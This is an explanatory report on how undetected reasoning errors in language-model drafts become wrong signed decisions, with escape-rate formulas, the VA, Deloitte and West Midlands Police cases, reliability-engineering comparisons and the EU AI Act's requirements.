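# Undetected reasoning errors in AI-assisted decisions: setting reliability requirements and testing whether they are met

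## How a reasoning error becomes a wrong decision

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of human writing and produces text. Professionals use these models to summarise files, weigh evidence and propose conclusions. A doctor may ask one for a likely diagnosis, a lender for an assessment of a borrower, or a benefits officer for a recommendation on a claim. In many of these uses, the model produces a draft, meaning a conclusion and the stated reasons for it. A person then reads the draft, accepts or changes it, and signs the final decision, for which they are responsible.

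If the reviewer notices that a draft is wrong, the main loss is time. Faulty reasoning is more serious when the system signals no uncertainty and the reviewer misses the error. The patient, borrower or claimant then receives a wrong decision with a human signature on it, and quite possibly nobody ever finds out. Anyone deciding whether to approve such a system for a hospital, bank or ministry needs some idea of how often this will happen.

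Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) credit this technique with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. They also describe the models' abilities as "jagged" because a system that answers expert-level questions may still fail at a task as simple as counting the objects in a picture. Assuming that whoever got the hard part right probably got the easy part right too works fairly well with human colleagues, but not with these models.

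### What can be wrong with a draft

Suppose a bank employee asks a model whether a toy shop can repay a loan. The model's draft might mention a nonexistent supply contract with a department store. People usually call this kind of fabricated fact a hallucination.

Or the draft might copy the shop's November and December sales correctly, multiply them by six to estimate yearly sales, and conclude that the shop can afford the repayments. Toy shops sell much of their stock before Christmas, so the estimate is far too high and the bank makes a bad loan. This is a reasoning error, meaning a wrong inference, a missing consideration or an unsuitable method in the steps from the evidence to a conclusion.

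The same multiplication can also be harmless. If the owner has enough savings to pay off the loan tomorrow, "lend" is the right answer, even though the draft reached it by unsound reasoning. Anyone who checks only the conclusions will mark this draft as correct, but the same reasoning could lead to a bad loan if the next toy shop's owner has no savings.

The draft might omit a tax debt recorded on page 40 of the file, even if all its sentences are true and its calculations correct. If the debt should have changed the answer, the omission is also a reasoning error (a missing consideration), but it deserves its own name because the reviewer has no faulty sentence to find.

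*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes, among many other types, referential errors, where the model invents or misattributes a source, and inferential errors, where valid premises lead to an invalid conclusion. For someone about to sign, the two differ in what it takes to find them. The employee can check the invented contract by calling the department store, which takes no expertise and gives a yes or no answer. To test the sales estimate, the employee has to know that toy sales are seasonal and think to ask which months the figures cover. Comparing the draft with the accounts line by line would not reveal the error, because every figure matches.

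An opinion piece in Observer, whose author has ties to the research firm Knit, makes the same point about market research. Every number in the slides can be correct even if the survey went to the wrong customers, forty people were treated as a market segment, or a correlation was treated as a cause. The author adds that polish used to be a sign to executives that skilled people had probably spent weeks on the question. It is now a much less useful sign, because a model writes up a weak analysis as fluently as a strong one.

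An experiment by Oliveira and colleagues offers some support for this. People judged the answers of several language models over three rounds, and often conflated criteria such as correctness, relevance and groundedness (roughly, whether the evidence supports the claim). As the tasks grew denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. The evaluators were scoring answers for a study and were not accountable for a decision. A judge or a surgeon might read more carefully, but a heavy caseload might prevent that.

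### From draft to decision

Two things can stop a wrong draft on its way to becoming a wrong decision. The system may mark the draft as doubtful or decline to answer, and if it does neither, the reviewer may spot the error. Four rates describe the path:

- the draft error rate, *q*, is the share of drafts that would produce a wrong decision if someone followed them;
- the flag rate, *f*, is the share of wrong drafts that the system itself marks as doubtful or declines to answer;
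- the catch rate, *d*, is the share of unflagged wrong drafts that review corrects before the decision;
- the escape rate, *e*, is the share of all decisions that are wrong because a draft error got past both the flags and the reviewers.

If staff put right every error that the system flags, then

*e* = *q*(1 − *f*)(1 − *d*)

If an agency has 10,000 cases and *q* is 4%, *f* is 50% and *d* is 60%, the model produces 400 wrong drafts. The system flags 200 of them, which staff correct. The other 200 reach reviewers looking like any other draft. Reviewers correct 120, and the agency issues 80 wrong decisions, so *e* is 0.8%. These numbers are illustrative; a real catch rate has to come from testing real reviewers.

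The agency's managers see the 320 errors that were found and corrected, but nobody at the agency sees the 80 that escaped. The corrections prove only that the safeguards work some of the time, although they can make the safeguards look reliable. The records would look the same whether 80 errors had escaped or 800.

Because the formula is a product, halving any one factor halves the result. The agency could cut wrong decisions from 80 to 40 by using a model that errs in 2% of drafts, a system that flags 75% of its errors, or reviewers who catch 80% of the errors the system doesn't flag.

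However, *d* covers only the wrong drafts that carry no flag. Their errors may well be harder to catch, so a catch rate measured on all wrong drafts can overstate *d*. Suppose half of the 400 wrong drafts contain blatant errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and half contain subtle errors, of which they catch 30%. In a test on all 400, the reviewers would catch 60% of the errors. If the system flags exactly the drafts with blatant errors, the reviewers see only the 200 subtle ones and correct 60. That leaves 140 wrong decisions, not the 80 that the formula gives if *d* is set to 60%.

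The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. In the example, 9,600 drafts reach the right answer. If reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of them, they add 96 wrong decisions, more than the 80 that escaped review. An agency that tells its staff to be more suspicious could therefore lower *e* and still issue more wrong decisions in total. Because *q* counts only drafts that would lead to a wrong decision, the formula also excludes drafts that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning.

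### Automation bias

The catch rate depends on how people read advice from a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking (errors of commission) or to miss what the automation did not point out (errors of omission).

A loan officer who sees "lend" in the AI's draft and signs, without asking which months the sales figures cover, has followed wrong advice. Another officer might verify every figure in the draft but miss the tax debt on page 40 of the file because the draft doesn't mention it. An instruction to "check the output carefully" therefore offers little protection against omissions. To find them, the reviewer has to go back to the evidence, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

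### Blood-pressure claims at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

A case from before language models were widely used in offices shows each step from a reasoning error to a wrong decision. In December 2021 the Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of the Department of Veterans Affairs that decides disability claims, began to automate some of its work on high blood pressure. A rules-based search program pulled readings and medications from medical records and compiled a summary sheet. A human rater then decided whether the veteran should get a higher disability rating. The department's inspector general reviewed two random samples of 30 claims each, from a total of 183, and published the results in VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023). Human raters had made the wrong decision on 16 of the 60 claims, or 27%.

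Of the 60 sheets, 28 had duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence, and one sheet gave a reading dated 1902 for a veteran born in 1959. Yet VA OIG attributed the wrong decisions mainly to unclear guidance. The rating depends on the "predominant" blood pressure, meaning the most common or prevailing one. A project leader had told raters by email that a single reading could establish this if it fitted the other evidence, but the claims manual calls for three readings at a disability examination. When the agency later applied a three-reading policy to 35 cases that raters had decided on one reading, 27 needed correction and eight did not.

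The standard partly determines what counts as an error here. The department's lawyers saw minimal risk in relying on one reading, while a later medical opinion held that one reading would not be enough. But the benefits administration accepted the inspectors' findings.

One of the claims is a clear example of a rater missing what the automation did not point out. The sheet listed two readings, one high enough for an increase. A third reading from the same day, too low for an increase, was in the treatment records but not on the sheet. The rater appears to have looked only at the two listed readings and granted an increase that the evidence did not support. Every sheet carried a note telling raters to check other sources by hand. Raters told the inspectors that, despite the note, they risked deciding from the sheet alone.

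Outsiders discovered the errors by deciding a random sample of claims again. Internal reviewers had checked 167 sheets and reported 100% accuracy, but a contractor later examined 37 and found errors on every one. The ordinary quality checks had covered three of the 183 decisions and found no errors. The department's press secretary told Fox News that the claims dated from the prototype stage, and officials stressed that the system never made final decisions. Both points are fair, but there were errors in the final decisions.

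Checks on automated work have remained weak since the prototype. In *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), VA OIG examined a different system, which generates the rating decisions and letters itself. VA OIG estimated that at least 2% of the system's decisions contained legal errors, and found that quality review was less rigorous for automated claims than for traditional ones.

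### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns about the report, which are detailed in correspondence that DEWR (2025) released under freedom-of-information law. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they do not exist, and an article by another author that could not be traced. According to the journalist's enquiry, it also cited an article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and in support of a point the article does not make.

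Deloitte told the government that its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment, A$97,587.11 of a A$439,000 contract (Storyboard18, *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*, 2025). In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

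The client, DEWR, also had a chance to notice the invented works, because its officials were looking at the footnotes. Days before delivery, they sent Deloitte a list of broken footnote links under the heading of formatting. It is unclear whether those links had anything to do with the invented works.

Deloitte corrected the references and the court summary and maintained that its findings and recommendations stood. They may be sound even though some of the support cited for them was false, but an outsider could confirm that only by redoing much of the review. The department replaced the corrected version with another on 3 February 2026, according to the web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

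### The football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group of Birmingham City Council decided, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police, that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. The police material referred to a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, explained in a letter to Parliament how the error reached the advisory group. On 5 September an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain, and emailed the result to the silver commander, who ran the tactical planning. The commander noted it in his plan. The intelligence manager repeated it at a meeting of senior officers on 17 September, and the advisory group received it in a written report dated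 23 October. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, by the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), says the silver commander prepared that report, apparently with approval from the top of the force.

The false match probably did not cause the ban by itself, since the written report it appeared in came a week after the decision. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police letter of 10 October, before the decision, already contained questionable claims about disorder in Amsterdam, and that some of these came from an AI search. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and saw confirmation bias, the habit of accepting whatever fits an existing belief.

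Press reports in November questioned the police account, and on 1 December MPs asked about the match. The chief constable denied that AI was the source, both then and on 6 January. He learned of the Copilot search on 9 January, and the Home Affairs Committee accepted that nobody had told him before. This complicates any explanation based on automation bias, because officers further along the chain may have mistaken the AI's answer for a colleague's research.

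### Why the known cases mislead

None of the three cases is a clear example of a language model reasoning badly from true facts and a reviewer signing the result. Only the blood-pressure claims involve reasoning errors in the strict sense, and the unsuitable method came from an email and the raters who followed it. The program's own errors were omissions and garbled readings. The West Ham match and Deloitte's missing books were fabricated, although the alleged misuse of Carney's article in the Deloitte case comes closer to a reasoning error.

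Wrong decisions caused by reasoning errors may not be rare, because a bad inference is harder to detect than a fabrication. A scholar knows which books she has written, and opposing lawyers can search for a cited case and find that it does not exist, which is how courts have come to sanction lawyers for invented citations. Checking the facts does not expose a bad inference if the facts are true. Later events do not reliably expose it either. A bank eventually learns which loans go unpaid, but it never learns that a borrower it refused would have paid. One veteran in the inspectors' sample lost his claim on a single reading and had no obvious way to know that the rater should have ordered an examination first.

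An example with invented numbers illustrates how far this can distort the picture. Suppose one in ten signed fabrications becomes public, but only one in a thousand signed reasoning errors does. If a newspaper archive contained ten fabrications and one reasoning error, there would be about 100 signed fabrications and 1,000 signed reasoning errors in total. Nobody knows the real proportions. Estimating them requires drawing cases at random, including those nobody has complained about, and working through them again from the evidence, as the inspectors did with the 60 claims.

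## Deciding how rare undetected errors must be

No office gets every case right, with or without AI, so whoever approves a system has to choose an acceptable rate of wrong decisions. One way is to find the point where further checking would cost more than the errors it would prevent. Another is to measure how often the existing process goes wrong and refuse anything worse. Safety engineers start from the harm people will tolerate and work backwards to a failure rate. These methods can give quite different limits for the same office.

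A limit such as "below 1%" also needs a definition of failure and a description of the cases it covers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim means little without both of these and supporting evidence. They count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and a case as a success if the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person.

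The escape rate *e* counts only wrong decisions, so it excludes unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. An approver who worries that such reasoning will do harm next time can set a second limit, on unsound drafts. Somebody then has to read the reasoning even in drafts that reached the right answer, which takes a lot of work.

### What an undetected error costs

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, treats checking as a search. A reviewer receives a draft that is wrong with probability *q*. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

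*s*(*V*) = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of the errors in 5 minutes and 86% in 10, with fewer found in each extra minute than in the one before. Repairing an error the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes, while a missed error takes up *c* minutes of someone's time later.

Suppose reviewers have spent some time on every draft, and a share *p* of all drafts still contains an error that nobody has found. One more minute per draft would find an error in about *p*/κ of the drafts, and each find would save *c* − *R* minutes. The extra minute therefore pays for itself as long as *p* is above

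*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, *R* at 10 and *c* at 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to put right. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the model errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, checking takes more time than it saves. If the model errs more often, reviewers should check until the share of drafts with an unfound error has fallen to 0.85%. An escape rate above 0.85% therefore fails the requirement, because more checking would save more time than it takes.

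The best checking time works out at κ ln(*q*/*q*†), which gives these values for the example:

| Draft error rate *q* | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate *d* | Escape rate *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |

An office that replaces a model with a 10% error rate with one that has a 2% error rate saves eight minutes of checking per draft but issues just as many wrong decisions. Halving *q* halves *e* only if the catch rate stays the same. Here the catch rate falls, because reviewers who correctly weigh checking time against the harm from missed errors stop sooner when there is less to find. The escape rate improves only once the model makes so few errors that its drafts are not worth checking.

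Making errors easier to find reduces escapes. If every claim in a draft came with a link to the right page of the file and κ fell to 2 minutes, the threshold would drop to 0.34%. Lijo presents these results as predictions and has not tested them on people, although he ran an experiment on AI reviewers.

### Why trusting too much costs more than trusting too little

A reviewer rarely knows the true draft error rate. Suppose it is 10% and she believes it is 1%. In Lijo's example, she then checks each draft for less than a minute, when 12 minutes would have been best, and 8.5% of her decisions are wrong. She saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time she would have spent on repairs, but the extra errors later lead to a loss of about 46 minutes per draft. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft.

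Now suppose she believes every draft is wrong. She checks each one for about 24 minutes and misses almost no errors. She wastes some time, but the net loss is only 7 minutes per draft.

In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor *m* loses κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft, if *q* is high enough that she does some checking. She loses 6.7κ minutes if she trusts the drafts ten times too much (*m* = 10), but only 1.4κ if she trusts them ten times too little (*m* = 1/10). Over-trust is worse because the number of escaped errors grows in direct proportion to the factor by which she is wrong, while extra checking time grows only with its logarithm. A manager who measures only review time will still prefer the reviewer who trusts too much.

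### What the cost model assumes

Lijo's formulas assume that each draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs are sound, and that reviewers never raise false alarms. They also assume that reviewers choose the checking time that minimises total cost, including costs to others, and read for all of that time even after finding an error. If reviewers stop at the first error, the escape rate is no longer constant and falls slightly as the model gets worse, from 0.84% when *q* is 2% to 0.60% when *q* is 30%. Lijo also tried two other search curves. The escape rate varied with those too, but over-trust never made the work slower or better.

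The search curve is a better model for finding wrong figures than for finding reasoning errors, because extra time does not help a loan officer who does not know that toy sales are seasonal.

If reviewers lack the knowledge to recognise a fifth of the errors, and the model errs in 10% of drafts, at least 2% of decisions will be wrong however long the reviewers check. A better model would then reduce the number of undetected errors. So the prediction that model quality doesn't affect the rate of undetected errors holds only for errors that reviewers can recognise.

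The limit also depends heavily on *c*, which Lijo does not measure. If an agency counts only the hour its staff spend reopening a case, the limit is 10%. With ten hours it is 0.85%, and with a hundred hours it is 0.08%. An agency most easily forgets the losses of a claimant who goes without money for months, or of a borrower who never learns that the refusal was a mistake. An approver should write down whose losses *c* includes before anyone calculates a limit from it.

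### Comparison with the process being replaced

The error rate of people working without AI is a natural benchmark, but few offices know what it is. In the blood-pressure claims, the agency's ordinary quality checks caught none of the errors that inspectors found by deciding a sample again. If an agency takes the old error rate from complaints and the new one from an audit, the new process will look far worse than it is. An independent audit therefore has to cover decisions made with and without the system, and the auditors should not know which are which.

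Lijo proposes this comparison and also weighs time against errors, by dividing the minutes saved per task by the increase in the share of wrong results. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per hundred tasks, the result is 600 minutes, so the tool is worth using only if an error does less harm than losing 600 minutes of work. This is easier than fully estimating the harm, because a manager may know that an error is worse than losing ten hours of work without knowing how much worse.

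He applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants a task chosen to lie just outside what GPT-4 did well. Consultants without AI gave the correct answer 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 were correct 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. A third group, given GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, did worst, with 60.0% correct in 26.2 minutes. Using the model saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes.

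GPT-4 is several generations old and the task was designed to induce errors, so these error rates don't indicate how current systems would perform. The experiment still shows why a baseline is useful. Without an unaided group to compare against, 70.6% might have looked like a respectable score on a hard problem.

The audit can distort the comparison. If it misses the same share of errors in both groups, the measured difference shrinks but does not change direction. If it is better at finding one kind of error, it can show a difference where none exists. This is a risk with reasoning errors in fluent drafts, because auditors may find a clerk's slip more easily than a well-written bad inference.

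The comparison must also include errors that reviewers introduce. If the old process gets 3% of cases wrong and reviewers in the new process add errors to 1%, the escape rate must be no higher than 2% for the new process to match the old one.

### Why matching the average may not be enough

Suppose an agency used to get 300 of 10,000 claims wrong, with the errors spread evenly across claimants. With the new system it still gets 300 wrong, but 200 of those errors affect the 1,000 claimants who do seasonal work. Their error rate has risen from 3% to 20%, while everyone else's has fallen to 1.1%. Because the overall rate is still 3%, the agency would miss this change if it checked only that figure. It could detect the change by setting an error limit for each group, provided that it audits enough cases from the smaller groups.

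Repeated errors are a separate problem. Fifty officers will make different mistakes, so a claimant whose officer misunderstood the rule on seasonal income can apply again and will probably get an officer who understands it. If one model drafts every decision and misunderstands the rule, the second application is likely to fail for the same reason. If the appeals staff use the same model, the appeal may fail too.

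Repeated errors are easier to put right, though, once someone has noticed them. The agency can correct the instruction and search its records for every claim with seasonal income. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. If an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its developers can fix those failures or keep the agent away from those tasks. They can do much less about an agent that fails just as often but unpredictably. But until someone discovers a repeated error, the same people keep receiving the same wrong decision.

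The old process may also have been bad. A new system that matched a 27% error rate would be no worse on average, but few people would call that rate acceptable.

### Working backwards from tolerable harm

Engineers who design protective equipment have dealt with hidden failures for decades. A chemical plant may have a pressure sensor connected to a valve that should close when the pressure in a pipe rises too high. Because the valve is normally open, nobody will notice that it is stuck open until the pressure rises, and by then it is too late. The international standard IEC 61508 sets out how to specify and assess such equipment.

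*Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), a handbook from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, defines the main terms. A failure is dangerous if it would stop the equipment from acting when needed. A dangerous failure is undetected if neither the automatic self-tests nor the staff notice it during ordinary work. Diagnostic coverage is the share of failures that the self-tests detect. It resembles the flag rate *f*, since both measure how often a system reveals its own faults.

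For a single device, PR electronics, a manufacturer, gives the simplest formula for the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), meaning the chance that the device fails to act when someone needs it:

PFD = λ*T*/2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and *T* is the number of hours between full tests. The device may fail at any time between two tests, so on average a failure stays hidden for half the interval.

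The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from an industry group, describes a pressure transmitter with 13 dangerous failures per ten million hours. Its self-tests detect 8 of these, so its diagnostic coverage is 8/13, or 62%. The other 5 give a λ of 0.0000005 per hour, and with one full test a year, *T* is 8,760 hours. The PFD is then 0.0022, which means the transmitter will fail on roughly one demand in 460. Testing it twice a year would halve the PFD.

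The simple formula assumes that each test finds every hidden failure. If the annual test finds only 90% of them, and the rest remain until the plant replaces the transmitter after ten years, the probability almost doubles, to 0.0042. Rare failures that a test misses can matter as much as common ones that it finds, because they go uncorrected for longer.

The standard groups protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that a plant needs only occasionally, the bands are:

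| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without protection, decide how often they could tolerate it, and choose a level that reduces the first rate to the second. An office can do the same. Suppose an agency with 10,000 cases a year will tolerate at most five seriously harmful wrong decisions a year, and one escaped error in ten causes serious harm. It can then accept at most 50 escaped errors a year, so *e* must be no higher than 0.5%.

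In an office, a wrong draft is like a rise in pressure, and the flags and reviewers are like the valve. If the model errs in 4% of drafts, the agency's safeguards must stop seven out of every eight wrong drafts. With a flag rate of 50% and a catch rate of 60%, they stop only four out of five. That reduces the risk by a factor of five, too little even for SIL 1. The agency also needs its reviewers to stop a wrong draft 400 times a year, whereas a plant might need its valve less than once a year.

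### Random faults and repeated errors

The formula λ*T*/2 describes parts that wear out at unpredictable moments. Hauge and colleagues distinguish these random hardware failures from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design, operation or maintenance. A software bug or a valve installed backwards can cause systematic failures. Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate probabilities for random hardware failures and address systematic ones through careful design and procedures.

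Reasoning errors are systematic. A model that multiplies a toy shop's Christmas sales by six will probably do the same for the next toy shop, because the error doesn't come from wear. The model has no failure rate per hour, and an annual test won't return it to working order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind the failures.

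*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) offers a good reply to this objection in its analysis of an image-recognition model in an emergency braking system. The model always gives the same response to the same image, so its mistakes are systematic. But the images arrive at random, so the share of wrong responses behaves like a probability. In the same way, a lender can meaningfully say that a model gets 2% of applications wrong, even if it gets every application from a toy shop wrong.

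That 2% depends on both the model and the applicants. If toy shops make up 2% of applicants for most of the year and 10% in September, when they borrow to buy stock, the error rate rises fivefold even though the model hasn't changed. Reliability engineers call the mix of cases an operational profile, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to weight failures by how often each kind of task occurs. An escape rate requirement should therefore specify the model version and the mix of cases, and a change in either is a reason to measure again.

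Even then, someone has to judge which decisions were wrong, whereas the result of a coin toss is plain to see. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that the people or models who assess a language model's answers may disagree or share a bias.

Systematic errors do the most damage to calculations that multiply the failure probabilities of several safeguards. Three transmitters, any two of which can trigger the valve, should be far safer than one. In the 61508 Association's example, such a group would fail on about 0.002% of demands if the transmitters failed independently. But the example assumes that 10% of hidden failures have a shared cause, such as the same faulty calibration, which raises the figure to 0.024%. Shared causes account for over nine-tenths of that risk.

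The overlap may be much larger with language models. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate error rates underestimated how often they both failed. An office that uses the same model to write and check drafts cannot assume that two 5% error rates combine into 0.25%.

The plant also has a safe way to fail, which an office usually lacks. If the valve closes for no reason, production stops and the company loses money, but the pipe does not burst. A benefits agency has no equivalent, since refusing every doubtful claim would harm people who were entitled to the money.

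Offices can therefore also work backwards from tolerable harm, but they cannot use the formula for wear or the multiplication of independent safeguards. Hauge and colleagues also warn that suppliers' predicted failure rates are often at least ten times lower than those operators experience, partly because manufacturers leave out failures they attribute to the user. A vendor's accuracy figure has the same weakness if it ignores how staff will use the drafts.

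### Severity, irreversibility and autonomy

The limit should be stricter when errors do more harm. In the cost model, *c* reflects severity, and raising it tenfold lowers the threshold to about a tenth. A single average for the whole office may still mislead. If most escaped errors delay a payment by a day but a few leave a family without a home, the office needs a separate limit for the second kind, because it could otherwise meet the overall limit by eliminating only trivial errors.

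Irreversibility also raises *c*. An amputation is permanent, whereas a bank can reverse a wrong account charge in a few minutes and apologize. Many decisions fall in between because they can be reversed only if someone finds the error. If a veteran has no reason to suspect that a refusal was wrong, it is as final for him as one the law does not allow him to challenge. The possibility of appeal should therefore lower *c* only as far as people actually discover errors and appeal in time.

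Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise as a system acts with less human review. They write that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable on its own. The formula for the escape rate shows how much stricter the requirement becomes. Suppose the limit for *e* is 0.85%. With a flag rate of 50% and a catch rate of 60%, the model can err in at most about 4.2% of drafts. If the office removes the reviewers, that maximum falls to 1.7%, and if the system has no flags either, it falls to 0.85%.

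Requiring a person to sign off on a system's decisions does not by itself make the system less autonomous. If reviewers approve everything because they have 90 seconds per file, the catch rate is close to zero and the model needs to be as accurate as one that acts alone. The requirement should therefore depend on the office's measured catch rate. Autonomy can also be a reason to lower the limit for *e* itself, because a system that pays, refuses or deletes without waiting for approval may repeat an error thousands of times before anyone can stop it.

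### A ceiling beside the cost calculation

Some people will object to deriving a limit from expected loss, because adding up minutes treats ten hours lost by one person as equal to one minute saved on each of 600 files. If that person has been wrongly refused asylum, saving a minute on each of the other files does not obviously justify the harm. People can object in this way without claiming that the loss is infinite, by arguing that a right protects its holder against this kind of trade.

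Lijo's model is less suited to catastrophic losses. It assumes that everyone is neutral about risk, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million hours counts the same as losing one hour for certain. This is reasonable for small losses that average out over many cases, but it is a poor guide when a single decision could ruin a bank, because the bank would not survive to benefit from the savings on its other decisions. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well either, and a tenfold error in the estimate changes the answer tenfold.

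Both objections are sound, but the cost calculation is still useful. An office can set a hard ceiling for the errors it refuses to trade off, and use expected cost only to choose among arrangements that stay below the ceiling. Similarly, when Rabanser and colleagues score AI agents, they leave safety violations out of the overall average and treat them as hard constraints, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average.

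Suppose the agency's cost calculation gives a limit of 0.85%, the comparison with the old process gives 2%, and the tolerable level of harm gives 0.5%. The agency should adopt 0.5% as its limit for errors in general, since that satisfies all three. It might also set a limit of 0.01% for errors that cause someone to lose their home.

Rejecting even a 0.01% error rate, as a strict defender of rights might, would mean that an office had to stop deciding cases by hand as well. A stronger objection is that some rights don't depend on error rates. A claimant may be entitled to a hearing and to reasons that a human can defend, even if the decision is correct, and a ceiling on errors provides neither.

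It is hard to prove that a system meets a very low ceiling. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 randomly chosen cases with no such error, which is three years of this agency's work. If the agency cannot wait that long, it can keep housing cases out of the system and have an officer decide them from the evidence.

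## What laws, regulators and professional rules require

Few laws set a numerical limit that an agency could compare with its own limit on undetected errors, such as 0.5%. Most of the rules on AI-assisted decisions in Europe and the United States require someone to test the system and a competent person to oversee it. Those that mention accuracy usually require an "appropriate" level and leave the agency or its supplier to choose the figure.

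The rules also differ in how binding they are. An organisation that breaks the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) risks a heavy fine. Guidance from a US regulator usually explains how officials interpret a statute, or describes practices they consider sound, and a company may comply in another way. A management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 binds only organisations that adopt it or promise a customer that they will.

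### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Others are listed by use in Annex III, including systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work.

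Article 15 requires the provider to design a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state that level and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use, but Article 15 sets no minimum. Article 9 comes closer to a reliability requirement, because the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. A provider could set a 5% limit on the draft error rate, meet it, declare it and comply, as long as it can defend 5% as appropriate for that use.

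A declared accuracy figure of this kind describes the system's output, so it helps an office estimate *q*, but it doesn't cover the people who read the drafts. For them, Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. That is weak protection, because a loan officer can know about automation bias and still not think to ask which months the toy shop's sales figures cover.

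Article 14 sets one numerical requirement, for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Because the number only counts reviewers, the requirement would be met even if both made the same mistake.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article does not set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that these people must catch. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

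Article 6 exempts some systems on the Annex III list from being classed as high-risk if they only perform a preparatory task and do not materially influence the decision. Suppliers would have a weak case for claiming this exemption for the drafting tools discussed here, because the drafts recommend a conclusion that the reviewer usually signs. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates such things as their finances, health or reliability.

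None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III uses such as employment, education and credit assessment. For systems inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain every article described above.

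Under the Act's transitional rules, most systems already on the market come under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly after the deadline, although systems meant for public authorities must comply eventually. It will therefore matter a good deal whether replacing one language model with its successor counts as a significant change.

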